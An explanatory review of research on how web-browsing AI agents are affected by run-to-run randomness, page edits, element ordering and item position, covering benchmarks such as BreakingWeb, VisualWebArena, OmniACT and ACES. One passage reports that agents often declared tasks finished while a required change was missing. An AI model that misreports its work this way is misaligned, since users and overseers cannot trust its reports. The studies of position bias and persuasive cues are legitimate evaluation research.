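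Many testers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick its most probable token each time, but some variation remains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each of six coding agents. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark on live websites, the standard deviation over three runs at temperature 0 was at most 1.4 points. A net drop of 2 points from one run per condition is therefore weak evidence that a page change hurt performance.

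Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate chance from sensitivity to changes in the environment on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and web tasks. Chance alone had a large effect. An agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. They then counted the tasks that each agent completed in three out of three runs, once with the environment unchanged throughout and once with purely cosmetic changes in two of the three runs.

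Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a significant drop by McNemar's test. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not significant, and Kimi 2.5 barely moved from 35.7%. Because one run in each altered set used the unchanged environment, these drops may somewhat understate the effect of the changes. Still, the results suggest that much of the apparent sensitivity of GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 to cosmetic changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

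### BreakingWeb and its human control

An edit can also make a task harder for everyone. If a new layout hides the price of the floor lamp behind a tiny icon, people will miss it too, and the agent's failure is weak evidence about how models read structure. Researchers can check for this by giving people the same pairs of pages.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, did this for part of BreakingWeb, a benchmark with seven self-hosted copies of consumer websites, including a shop, an email service and a brokerage. The published version pairs each of its 519 tasks with one intervention. An earlier version was called both WebStress and PrimBench, and its documentation, *PrimBench*, lists 519 tasks and 530 interventions.

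The interventions act at four points: the data a site starts with, the records on its server, the network traffic, and the page in the browser. Each intervention has a label for the main skill that recovery requires, such as waiting, backtracking or checking that an action worked. Success depends on the final state of the site's records, not on what the page displays or the agent reports. This matters because in about three quarters of the classified failures of the six text-based agents, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing.

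The success rates of those six agents, all running in Browser Use, fell by 22.9 percentage points on average (range 17.9 to 27.6). Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.1% to 44.5% and failed 41.7% of the tasks it had completed on the unmodified sites. These figures imply that about 156 of its 519 cases went from success to failure and 13 from failure to success, a flip rate of roughly 33% and an imbalance too large to be due to chance.

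Very few of the catalogue's injections change the page's structure, though. It contains 210 that fake a successful response from the server, but only 15 that shuffle a list and 39 that alter the page in the browser. Some of those 39 also change what the page does, for instance by ignoring the first few clicks. So the 22.9 points are a poor estimate of structural robustness, although they are a good example of a paired measurement.

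As a human control, participants attempted 140 of the tasks in both conditions. Their success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% on an immediate second attempt. Yin and colleagues emphasise the second attempts, and describe the agents' drop as three to five times larger than the human one. But the agents began every run without memory, so people's first attempts are the closer comparison, and the agents' drop is about two to three times larger than the drop on those. The human estimate is also rough, because four people did most of the work, a different person handled each version of a task, and their first-attempt success on unmodified sites ranged from 60% to 89%. In *StressWeb*, by contrast, people scored 100% in every condition.

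One of BreakingWeb's interventions shows why fairness needs checking case by case. The agent is told to find the cheapest item in a shop's electronics category and put it in the cart. The original answer is a $7.99 charging cable. The intervention adds three similar products at the same price, but the scoring still accepts only the original cable, so an agent that picks one of the others fails even though it has arguably followed the instruction. The intervention also makes the site ignore the first two attempts to add anything to the cart, so a failure could come from either change.

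Adding content to a page can also change its structure. When Yin and colleagues increased the number of near-duplicate items, scores did not fall steadily, and they point out that extra items also change the layout and which candidate comes first. The results were clearer when they varied how many requests the site falsely reported as successful, from zero to three. Success fell with each increase for all three agents they tested.

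### Floors and worst cases

A drop measured in percentage points can understate the effect on an agent that rarely succeeds to begin with. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 fell from 10.2% to 5.6% on BreakingWeb. That is a drop of 4.6 points, compared with 27.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 lost 45% of its successes and Gemini lost 38%. Retention, the share of the original success rate that remains, corrects for the low starting point. It is unstable here, though, because GPT-5.4's two scores correspond to only about 53 and 29 tasks.

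Another measure counts only the tasks the agent completed on the original page. By this measure, BreakingWeb's interventions broke 39.6% to 68.0% of them, depending on the agent. However, some of the original successes were lucky. The invented agent, which passes half of its tasks and has 17% change outcome between identical runs, would fail about one in six of its earlier successes on a second run with no edit. A fair version of this measure would subtract the failure rate on repeat runs.

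Averages can also hide failures that depend on the layout. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks on each of five layouts. The share of tasks it completes on all five is 90% if the same tasks fail every time, but could be as low as 50% if different tasks fail each time. For repeated runs, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* similarly reports both the share of tasks completed at least once in three runs and the share completed in all three.

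The average score across layouts suits a site owner planning an ordinary redesign. The worst layout's score matters more if somebody is choosing the layout to mislead the agent, but it is easy to exaggerate because scores vary by chance. With 200 tasks, if 17% of task outcomes change between identical runs, the best and worst scores among ten identical copies of a page would typically differ by about six points. A tester who searches for the worst layout should run that layout again and report the new score.

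### What each kind of test can attribute to structure

In a single-step test, the model gets one observation and one instruction, and has to identify one element. No earlier action can have gone wrong, so if the outcome changes reliably after the page is edited, the edit changed how the model found the element. Inspecting every case by hand is also practical. Wang and colleagues kept a step only if the target was correctly marked and the instruction was unambiguous in all four visual versions of the page.

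Single-step tests don't show how an error affects the rest of the task. An agent may notice a wrong click and go back, in which case the single-step result is too pessimistic. Small losses in reliability may also accumulate over many steps. If a change to the page lowered the reliability of each step from 98% to 96%, and the agent never recovered from an error, its success rate on a 15-step task would fall from about 74% to 54%.

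Full-task tests capture both effects, and on a self-hosted site that resets between runs, testers can attribute a drop in performance to the edit as a whole. These tests are less useful for finding where in the task the drop arises. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *ComponentBench* that a workflow may fail because of planning, losing track of progress, or one awkward control. Their benchmark falls between the two kinds of test. It has 2,910 short tasks that each centre on one component, such as a date picker, and take people 2.7 steps on average. A tester could also replay a full task up to the altered page and start the agent there, which would separate the effect of that page from earlier mistakes.

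Testing on live websites is the most realistic method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. A shop may change its layout, stock and prices in the same week, so a drop in score from May to June can't be attributed to structural changes alone. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports an audit of all 643 WebVoyager tasks by two annotators. It found ambiguous instructions, outdated fixed dates, and evaluation set-ups that differed too much for scores from different papers to be compared.

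A proxy partly solves this problem because it can alter a live page for half of the runs and leave it unchanged for the other half, on the same day. Kara and colleagues used their proxy in a similar way on WebVoyager's live sites, but to introduce faults rather than change layouts. When they delayed some scripts by ten seconds, the success rate rose by about 2 points, a change small enough to be chance.

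## What happens when page elements reach the model in a different order?

Often, only the order of a list of page elements shows which elements belong together. In the list on the left, each button comes right after its lamp's name and price, and only the elements an agent can click are numbered. The list on the right has the same nine elements in random order, with the buttons renumbered from the top.

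```
In tree order                    Shuffled
[]  [StaticText] [Desk lamp]     []  [StaticText] [$55]
[]  [StaticText] [$30]           [1] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]
[1] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]       []  [StaticText] [Clip lamp]
[]  [StaticText] [Floor lamp]    []  [StaticText] [Desk lamp]
[]  [StaticText] [$55]           [2] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]
[2] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]       []  [StaticText] [$18]
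[]  [StaticText] [Clip lamp]     []  [StaticText] [$30]
[]  [StaticText] [$18]           [3] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]
[3] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]       []  [StaticText] [Floor lamp]
```

A model can still tell from the shuffled list that the shop sells a floor lamp and that something costs $18, but not which lamp costs $18 or which button buys the floor lamp. There are six ways to match the prices to the names and six ways to match the buttons to the names, and nothing in the text shows which are correct.

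Random ordering also puts related elements far apart on longer pages. If $n$ elements are listed in random order, two given elements are neighbours with probability $2/n$, and they are $(n+1)/3$ lines apart on average. With 100 elements, a price has a 2% chance of being next to its product's name, and the average distance is about 34 lines.

Some formats show grouping in ways other than order. Raw HTML encloses each lamp in its own `<li>`, and a list with coordinates lets a model work out which elements are close together on the screen. If a shop moves the clip lamp's whole card to the front, the lamp's name, price and button stay together even in a flat list.

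A model can do without much of a page's nesting if the elements stay in order. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, tested a program that shrinks a page's HTML by replacing nested elements with their own contents, which leaves the order unchanged. They gave GPT-4o 52 snapshots of real web pages and asked which elements to act on. GPT-4o succeeded on 71% of the snapshots when the program removed 30% of the HTML tree's height, and on 73% when it removed 90%. Success fell to between 42% and 46% when the program removed all the nesting and all the attributes, such as class names, even though the order was still intact. Order alone was not enough, but the drop could have come from losing the last of the nesting, the attributes, or both.

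### Shuffling the list on VisualWebArena

*The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) reports the main experiment on element order. The experiment used an existing agent for VisualWebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites with tasks that involve images. At each step the agent received a set-of-marks screenshot and a text list of the page's elements in tree order, in roughly the format above. The researchers removed one attribute at a time from the list and measured how many tasks the agent still completed. To remove the order, they shuffled the list at random and renumbered the screenshot to match.

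A full run of the benchmark with GPT-4V could cost $800, and the original agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. Chi and colleagues therefore used only tasks labeled easy in the benchmark that the original agent had already completed.

| Removed from the text list | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.03% | 74.07% |
| HTML tags | 61.11% | 61.11% |
| Image captions | 46.30% | not run |
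| Alt text of images | 68.15% | 66.67% |
| Text of interactive elements | 53.70% | not run |
| Static text | 57.40% | not run |
| Interactive and static text | 35.18% | not run |
| Original order | 37.04% | 44.44% |

Each model completed about 40% fewer tasks when the page elements were listed in random order. For Gemini, this was almost as bad as removing both the interactive and the static text, although it could still try to read the removed text in the screenshot. GPT-4V completed 38.89% of the tasks with no text list and only about three more tasks with a shuffled one. Gemini completed only 3.70% without the list, so even a shuffled list helped it a lot.

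These percentages are consistent with 54 tasks, though the paper's appendix lists only 53 task numbers. Each task is worth 1.85 points, so the scores after removing the text and after removing the order differ by one task. Gemini completed about two more tasks without the alt text. This could be chance, since the models ran at temperature 1.0, or it could be because the captions often repeated the alt text.

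Repeat runs also varied. GPT-4V failed about a quarter of the tasks on the unchanged pages, even though the original agent, also running on GPT-4V, had completed all of them. Chi and colleagues put this baseline's variation at ±5.56 percentage points, or three tasks. GPT-4V's score with random order is 44.44% in the test of single attributes but 37.04% in a later comparison of orders. The lower figure may come from a second run. It is also identical to Gemini's score, so it may be a copying error.

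Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. GPT-4V went from completing 40 of the 54 tasks to completing 24. That net loss of 16 is significant at the 5% level by McNemar's test, no matter how many tasks changed in each direction. Gemini's loss of nearly 15 is significant unless the outcome of almost every task changed.

The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the advantage of tree order. The agent had solved every task with the list in that order, so the sample excluded any task it could solve only with a different order.

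Chi and colleagues also read through the agents' runs. They saw agents use neighbouring elements as clues to the right action, and struggle when elements that work together were far apart in the list. This supports the idea that order matters because it shows which elements belong together, but they didn't count how often they saw this behaviour.

A random shuffle disrupts a page far more than a real redesign would. A shop may move the cards, the menu or the filters, but it will almost always keep a product's price near its name. The experiment therefore shows how much these agents relied on order, but the drop of 27 to 30 points is a poor estimate of how much a redesign would reduce their performance.

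Smaller breaks in the order do occur on real pages. The stray help texts that Vardanyan found were at the end of the document because developers often put elements there to get around problems with CSS layering. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog on top. The accessibility tree listed the dialog's elements at the same level as the page behind it, and an agent running on Qwen3-VL-32B kept trying to use elements that the dialog blocked.

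### Finding an order when there is only a picture

Some applications have no useful tree, so a program has to detect the elements in the screenshot and choose an order for them. According to Chi and colleagues, earlier systems listed the elements in an arbitrary order, such as by the detector's confidence, which is effectively random relative to their positions on the screen.

The obvious alternative is to read the page from left to right and top to bottom. Chi and colleagues divided the screen into strips eight pixels high, so that tiny differences in vertical position wouldn't change the order, and read each strip from the left. On the lamp page, this gives all the names, then all the prices, then all the buttons. If the desk lamp is sold out and has no price, the first price in the list belongs to the second lamp, and a model that matches names to prices by counting will assign that price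 to the desk lamp.

Their other method was t-SNE, a technique that people mostly use to draw complicated data as a flat map. Here it places elements from the two-dimensional screen on a line. It first turns the distances on the screen into similarities $p_{ij}$, which are high for elements $i$ and $j$ that are close together. It then looks for positions $z_i$ on the line whose similarities

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\big(1+(z_i-z_j)^2\big)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\big(1+(z_k-z_l)^2\big)^{-1}}$$

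match the $p_{ij}$ as closely as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

t-SNE gives each element a position $z_i$ on a line, and sorting the elements by $z_i$ gives the list. The penalty is large if close neighbours on the screen end up far apart on the line, and small if distant elements end up close together. If the lamp cards are 300 pixels apart and the lines of text within a card are 40 pixels apart, t-SNE will probably keep each card together. The list may run backwards, though, because reversing the positions leaves the penalty unchanged.

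Chi and colleagues compared the methods on VisualWebArena and on OmniACT, which has 2,021 test tasks on 177 screenshots of desktop applications and websites. On OmniACT, the agent gets one screenshot and writes the actions for it. The action score requires both the right kind of action and the right element or text. Chi and colleagues tried two sources of elements on OmniACT: boxes that people had drawn for the benchmark's scoring, and the output of their own detector, trained on 67,530 interactive elements from 1,468 web pages.

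| Elements | Order | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, from the DOM | Tree | 64.03% | 74.07% | 27.79% |
| | Random | 37.04% | 37.04% | 20.37% |
| | Left to right | 38.88% | 53.70% | 29.63% |
| | t-SNE | 44.44% | 61.11% | 24.07% |
| OmniACT, drawn by people | Random | 57.29% | 61.52% | 28.67% |
| | Left to right | 61.04% | 65.88% | 33.65% |
| | t-SNE | 59.17% | 62.11% | 31.99% |
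| OmniACT, detected | Random | 39.59% | 44.63% | 18.88% |
| | Left to right | 45.21% | 47.38% | 21.58% |
| | t-SNE | 47.16% | 49.18% | 24.61% |

Llama 3 received only text. The VisualWebArena tests used its 70-billion-parameter version, and the OmniACT tests used the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4V was tested on only 100 of the OmniACT tasks.

Random order came last in all nine comparisons, and that consistency is better evidence than any single gap. The choice between t-SNE and left-to-right order is much less clear, since t-SNE did better in five comparisons and left-to-right order in four. On VisualWebArena, the gaps between them were only three or four tasks. All three models did better with t-SNE on detected elements and with left-to-right order on the boxes drawn by people. The detector produced about twice as many elements, so keeping neighbouring elements together may matter more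 when the list is long. For Gemini and GPT-4V, neither method came close to tree order where that was available.

The gaps are smaller on OmniACT, where the best order beats random order by about 4 to 8 points. This may be partly because the agent sees each screen only once, so an early mistake can't lead it to the wrong page. OmniACT also provides no tree order to compare with.

Chi and colleagues report that their complete system more than doubled the best earlier action score on OmniACT, from 11.60 to 23.34. These figures weight tasks differently from those in the table. Besides ordering elements with t-SNE, the new system used GPT-4V with screenshots, a new detector and simpler commands, while the earlier one used GPT-4 without screenshots. With Gemini, the simpler commands alone raised the score from 16.53 to 22.29, so most of the improvement may have little to do with order.

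### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this shuffle on web pages with a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest test, Takeshita and colleagues sorted elements by screen position, roughly left to right, grouped them into labelled regions, and gave the list to Qwen3-VL-32B for 358 tasks from OSWorld. The agent completed 13.4% of the tasks with this list and 15.6% with the ordinary accessibility tree, a difference of about eight tasks that could be chance. The effect also varied by application. With the sorted list, the agent completed 5 of 46 spreadsheet tasks instead of none, but none of the 15 email tasks instead of 4. Like the VisualWebArena results, these results give no reason to replace a usable tree order with screen order.

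Tests on other kinds of text suggest that order still affects recent models. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which Claude models chose an action from a table of twelve rows. After the rows were shuffled, Opus 4.8 chose the same action in 68 of 72 cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 53 and Haiku 4.5 in 51. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the test had no second run with the rows in their original order. Shuffling rows keeps each row's values together, so it resembles moving whole product cards more than scattering their contents.

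Long inputs may make the problem worse. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), a language model had to follow a path through a network of 128 nodes written out as text. It was right 94.0% of the time when the nodes on the path came first and in order, but only 37.3% when they came in reverse order about three quarters of the way through the text. A web page with thousands of elements could be similarly difficult if a label and its field are far apart, but nobody seems to have measured this.

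Depth-first order, the usual one for web pages, isn't always the best. In *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?* (2026), models wrote formal rules for software diagrams supplied as text. When all the classes came first instead of in depth-first order, GPT-5's navigation errors fell from 14 to 11, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's invalid outputs rose from 9 to 14. These counts are small, and the results may not apply to web pages, because the diagrams state which classes are connected and a model doesn't need to infer the connections from what is nearby.

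A program can make order matter less by merging related elements before the model reads them, because a label and its field stay together once they are one element. Ran, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *From User Interface to Agent Interface*, merged nodes this way on Android screens and web pages. This cut the tokens needed to describe a screen by about half, and the agents did as well as before or better.

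Making a model ignore order altogether would be a mistake on a flat list. *RoToR* (2025) presents a method for inputs whose order carries no meaning, and reports that shuffling significantly hurt ordinary models but not the modified ones. The method could suit a set of product cards if their order isn't a ranking. But if it treated every line as a separate item, the model couldn't tell the two lamp lists apart or match each lamp to its button.

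Stronger models could recover some of this information from a screenshot, where the floor lamp's button is still under the floor lamp. Gemini 1.5 Pro was poor at this in 2024, completing only 2 of the 54 tasks without the text list, but current models are probably much better. An agent that reads only the shuffled lamp list can't tell which button is right, however capable its model is. It could click one, check the cart and undo any mistake, but this takes extra steps and wouldn't help if the button places an order.

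## Does an item's position on the page change which item the model chooses?

If a shop reorders its lamp cards and an agent told to buy the floor lamp buys the clip lamp instead, the agent has failed to find the right element. If the user asks only for "a good lamp", any of the lamps could be a correct purchase. But an agent that buys whichever lamp comes first has a position bias, meaning it chooses an item because of where it appears rather than what it is.

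*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents miss products in some positions and whether they prefer products in others. It used ACES, a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, all visible in one screenshot without scrolling. In some trials, the products were in random positions and only one matched the budget, colour or brand named in the instruction. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes in these trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. When the request left the choice open, all three models favoured the top row, even though they could find products anywhere on the page.

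Part of the position effect may come from models overlooking differences between products. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. In some failures of this kind, the models explained their choices as if all the products were the same.

### Measuring the effect of a place

In a real shop, the top products may sell best because they are at the top, or because the shop puts its best products there. Allouah and colleagues separated these explanations by randomizing the products' positions. They created 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. Every scenario for a given kind showed the same eight products in a new random order, so each product landed in each slot about 62 times. If a product sells better in one slot than in another, its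 quality can't be the reason.

They also assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags at random, and randomly changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. This made it possible to estimate all the effects together. The statistical model, a conditional logit, gives each product $j$ a score

$$U_j = \beta_{\text{row}} + \beta_{\text{column}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_j) + \dots + \theta_j,$$

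where $\theta_j$ stands for the product's own appeal and the dots for tags, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent buys product $j$ is then

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

The table shows each slot's probability of being chosen, calculated from the published coefficients, if all eight products are identical. Without a position effect, each probability would be 12.5%.

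| Model (August 2025) | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

The models favor the same row but different columns. GPT-4.1 is by far the most likely to choose an item when it is in the top left corner, while Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly less likely to choose an item there than in the average position. These are estimates rather than direct counts, because the formula assumes that a column has the same effect in both rows.

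Price provides a way to express the size of the effect. A product that moves from the bottom row to the top gains $\beta_{\text{row}}$ in its score, and a higher price can cancel this gain. The break-even price is the old price multiplied by

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta_{\text{row}}/\beta_{\text{price}}}.$$

On this measure, moving an item from the bottom row to the top row offset a price increase of 113% for Claude Sonnet 4, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude would be as likely to choose a lamp at about $64 in the top row as the same lamp at $30 in the bottom row. The 113% and 91% figures are extrapolations, because most of the random price changes were much smaller and only about one price in 100 more than doubled.

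Position effects can change without notice. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. Allouah and colleagues repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed, but the top-row coefficient of Gemini 2.5 Flash had risen from 0.34 to 0.66 under the same model name. With the new coefficients, being in the top row offset a price increase of about 40%, up from 17%. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, still lists position effects that differ between models.

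Telling the models to ignore position helped only a little. The top-row coefficient fell by 9% for GPT-4.1, 17% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues describe the change for Claude as statistically insignificant, but judging by their standard errors, it was probably real.

Adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" made a much bigger difference. The top-row coefficients of Claude and GPT-4.1 fell to about 0.6, and all three models gave price several times more weight. Being in the top row then offset a price increase of only about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, and Gemini slightly preferred the bottom row. Position seems to matter most when the user gives the agent few other criteria for choosing.

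The bias also appeared without pictures, when Allouah and colleagues gave the models the products as a plain text list in JSON. For identical products, their coefficients imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first in the list 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first place, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Claude favoured the start of the list but avoided the first column on the page, so a model's position bias in one format is a poor guide to its bias in another.

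### When a fixed habit looks like indifference

Suppose a tester shows an agent two lamps, with the desk lamp first in half of the trials and the clip lamp first in the other half. Let $a$ be the share of desk-lamp-first trials in which the agent picks the desk lamp, and $b$ the share of clip-lamp-first trials in which it picks the desk lamp. The desk lamp's overall share is $(a+b)/2$, and the effect of position is $a-b$.

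An agent that tosses a coin has $a = b = 50\%$. An agent that always takes the first lamp has $a = 100\%$ and $b = 0\%$. Both choose the desk lamp half of the time overall, so the average doesn't reveal the second agent's preference for the first position. If the tester swaps the lamps, the second agent changes its purchase every time, while the coin-tosser changes its purchase only half of the time.

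Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed language models two product descriptions with the same price, rating and specifications, and asked which product to recommend. One description usually had an extra sentence, or cue, such as "Recommended by audio experts." Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials. For seven of the eight cues, it chose the product with the cue between 50% and 57% of the time. The model mostly ignored the products and chose by position, but someone who saw only those averages might conclude that it was resistant to advertising.

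The main measure in the study is a cue's price-equivalent, which is how much more the product with the cue can cost before the model stops favouring it. Buecheler and colleagues raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. Let $S(g)$ be the share of trials in which the model chooses it at a price premium $g$. The price-equivalent is

$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\},$$

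the smallest premium at which this share falls to half. To balance the order, they used four arrangements equally often: the cue on either product, and that product in either first or second place. A product's own appeal and its place then can't systematically favour the cue.

Balancing the order of the products keeps a position effect from being mistaken for a preference between products, but the result is still an average over two positions where the effects can be very different. For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9% overall, 16.2% when the product came first and 10.1% when it came second. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 7.1% in first place and zero in second, where it wasn't enough to overcome the model's tendency to choose the first product.

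GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of its 14,976 headphone trials. An agent would reach that rate if it automatically took the first product in about one trial in eight and ignored the order in the rest. GPT-4o's rate rose to about 65% when the cues were weak. When the two products were identical and had no cue, every model tested almost always chose the first.

Yet a small price increase on the first product was often enough to offset this preference. The increase needed was only 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14% for GPT-4o mini. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely reacted to price, and still favoured the first of two identical products when it cost 80% more.

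The 1% premium is far smaller than the doubling of price that Allouah and colleagues estimated for the top row, probably more because the tasks differed than because the models did. When two products are identical except for price, a small price difference settles the choice. In ACES, the agent has to weigh eight products with different ratings, reviews and tags, and no single fact decides. When Allouah and colleagues made all eight products identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper one in 99.5% of trials, wherever it was on the page. So position can decide close or confusing choices even if it has almost no influence on clear ones.

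The tendency to choose the first product was much stronger with screenshots. When Buecheler and colleagues put the two products side by side in one image, the model chose the first in every trial at equal prices. With a price difference of 30%, it still chose the first product 78% of the time. Since the more expensive product came first in half of the trials, the model must have chosen it in at least 56% of those. One of the two product photographs was more attractive than the other, and the model rated it slightly higher when it saw the pictures one at a time. Its choices between the two couldn't show this preference, because it chose whichever product came first and so picked each photograph 50% of the time.

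### Position among other visual cues

On a longer page, an agent may miss an item and so never compare it with the others. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, studied this with a test called VAF (visual attribute factors). They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR that list laptops, headphones, hotels and news stories. They took the first item on each page as the target and changed its appearance or position using only CSS, so its text and function stayed the same. The 48 variants covered background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, position on the page, card size, sharpness, and order among the items.

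The agents saw one screen at a time, could scroll up and down, and then clicked the item they chose. Yu and colleagues ran 50 trials per variant with each of four agents: UI-TARS 7B, GLM-4.1V-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenAI's computer-use agent. They recorded how often each agent clicked the target and how often it mentioned the target in its written reasoning.

Moving the target away from the top of the page was among the most damaging changes for all four agents. The table shows the effect of one such move for each agent, averaged over the websites.

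| Agent | New place of the target | Clicks on the target | Mentions of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | Last in the list | 25.6% → 11.1% | 55.6% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Sidebar | 32.0% → 8.0% | 55.0% → 25.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Last in the list | 28.0% → 3.0% | 41.4% → 32.7% |
| OpenAI's agent | Sidebar | 36.4% → 5.5% | 64.8% → 45.0% |

UI-TARS mentioned the target about half as often when it was last, and clicked it a little less than half as often. Most of its lost clicks could therefore come from failing to detect the item. GLM mentioned the target only a fifth less often but lost nine tenths of its clicks. It seems to have detected the item in most of the same cases and then chosen something else, which is closer to a true position bias.

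However, mentions are an imperfect sign of whether a model noticed an item. When the target had a green background, GLM clicked it in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%, so it must often have chosen the target without mentioning it. Also, websites often put advertisements in sidebars, so an agent that ignores a hotel there may be treating it as an advertisement, much as people do. The target started at the top of every page, so the test could hardly show whether a better position would have made the model choose it more often.

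Colour and size had large effects too. A coloured background raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. The click rate was 12 points higher for a card at 120% of its normal size than for one at 80%, and 20 points higher for a card at 150% than for one at 80%. Blurring the whole card reduced clicks in nearly all settings, but blurring only the picture usually made little difference, probably because the agents relied on the text.

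Yu and colleagues found that typeface, text colour and picture sharpness generally had the weakest effects, but this didn't hold for every agent. GLM clicked the target in 64% of trials with the typeface Merriweather, up from 28%. A barely visible blur of the picture cut Qwen3-VL-8B's click rate from 32% to 6%. GLM's click rate also differed by background colour, at 77% with green and 6% with purple. A shop that enlarges a card can reasonably expect more clicks from agents like these, but the effect of a particular colour or typeface is hard to predict without testing.

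### Position as evidence

Shops often put popular products first, so favouring the top of a page can be reasonable. Experiments that place products at random remove this link between position and quality, so they can count a reasonable preference as a bias.

Some of the results are hard to explain as a sensible use of rank. That would not make Claude Sonnet 4 avoid the first column on a page, or make Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from the right-hand side. It also can't justify paying 14% more for the first of two products that looked identical, as GPT-4o mini did. Nothing in that comparison suggested that the order was a ranking. However, choosing the first of two identical products does no harm if they have the same price.

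Telling the models to ignore position is an incomplete test, because they weren't told that the order was random. In a better experiment, researchers would tell the agent in some trials that the shop had sorted the products by relevance, and in others that the order was random. A model that used position as evidence would favour the top products only in the first case. Neither Allouah and colleagues nor Buecheler and colleagues tried this.

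People also favour some positions, so agents' choices need to be compared with people's. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the same changes to shop pages for agents and for people. The order of the products shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points. The largest shift in the agents' choices was at least 90 points, but that maximum is across changes to order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages, so it may not come from order. Order strongly affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, and better ratings couldn't overcome its effect.

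Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position had a smaller effect when agents could inspect products before buying. They compared 7,000 sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it did for people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list.

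Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, and so did less step-by-step thinking before answering. Where a model was less likely to choose items in the middle places, more effort always reduced this bias. This may partly explain the large effects in ACES, where Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models and switched off reasoning in Claude and Gemini. An agent that reasons for longer and opens several listings is probably less biased than one that chooses from a single screenshot, though Wadi and Ma didn't find that the bias disappeared.

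### Sellers, platforms and market researchers

The value of a position to a seller depends on which agents visit the shop, and it can change when a company updates its model. Paying for a better position could still make sense. In ACES, a "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to buy a product, but the benefit of being in the top row usually outweighed this effect. For example, if an agent buys a bottom-row product 10% of the time, moving it to the top row with a "Sponsored" tag would raise that share to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to the August 2025 coefficients.

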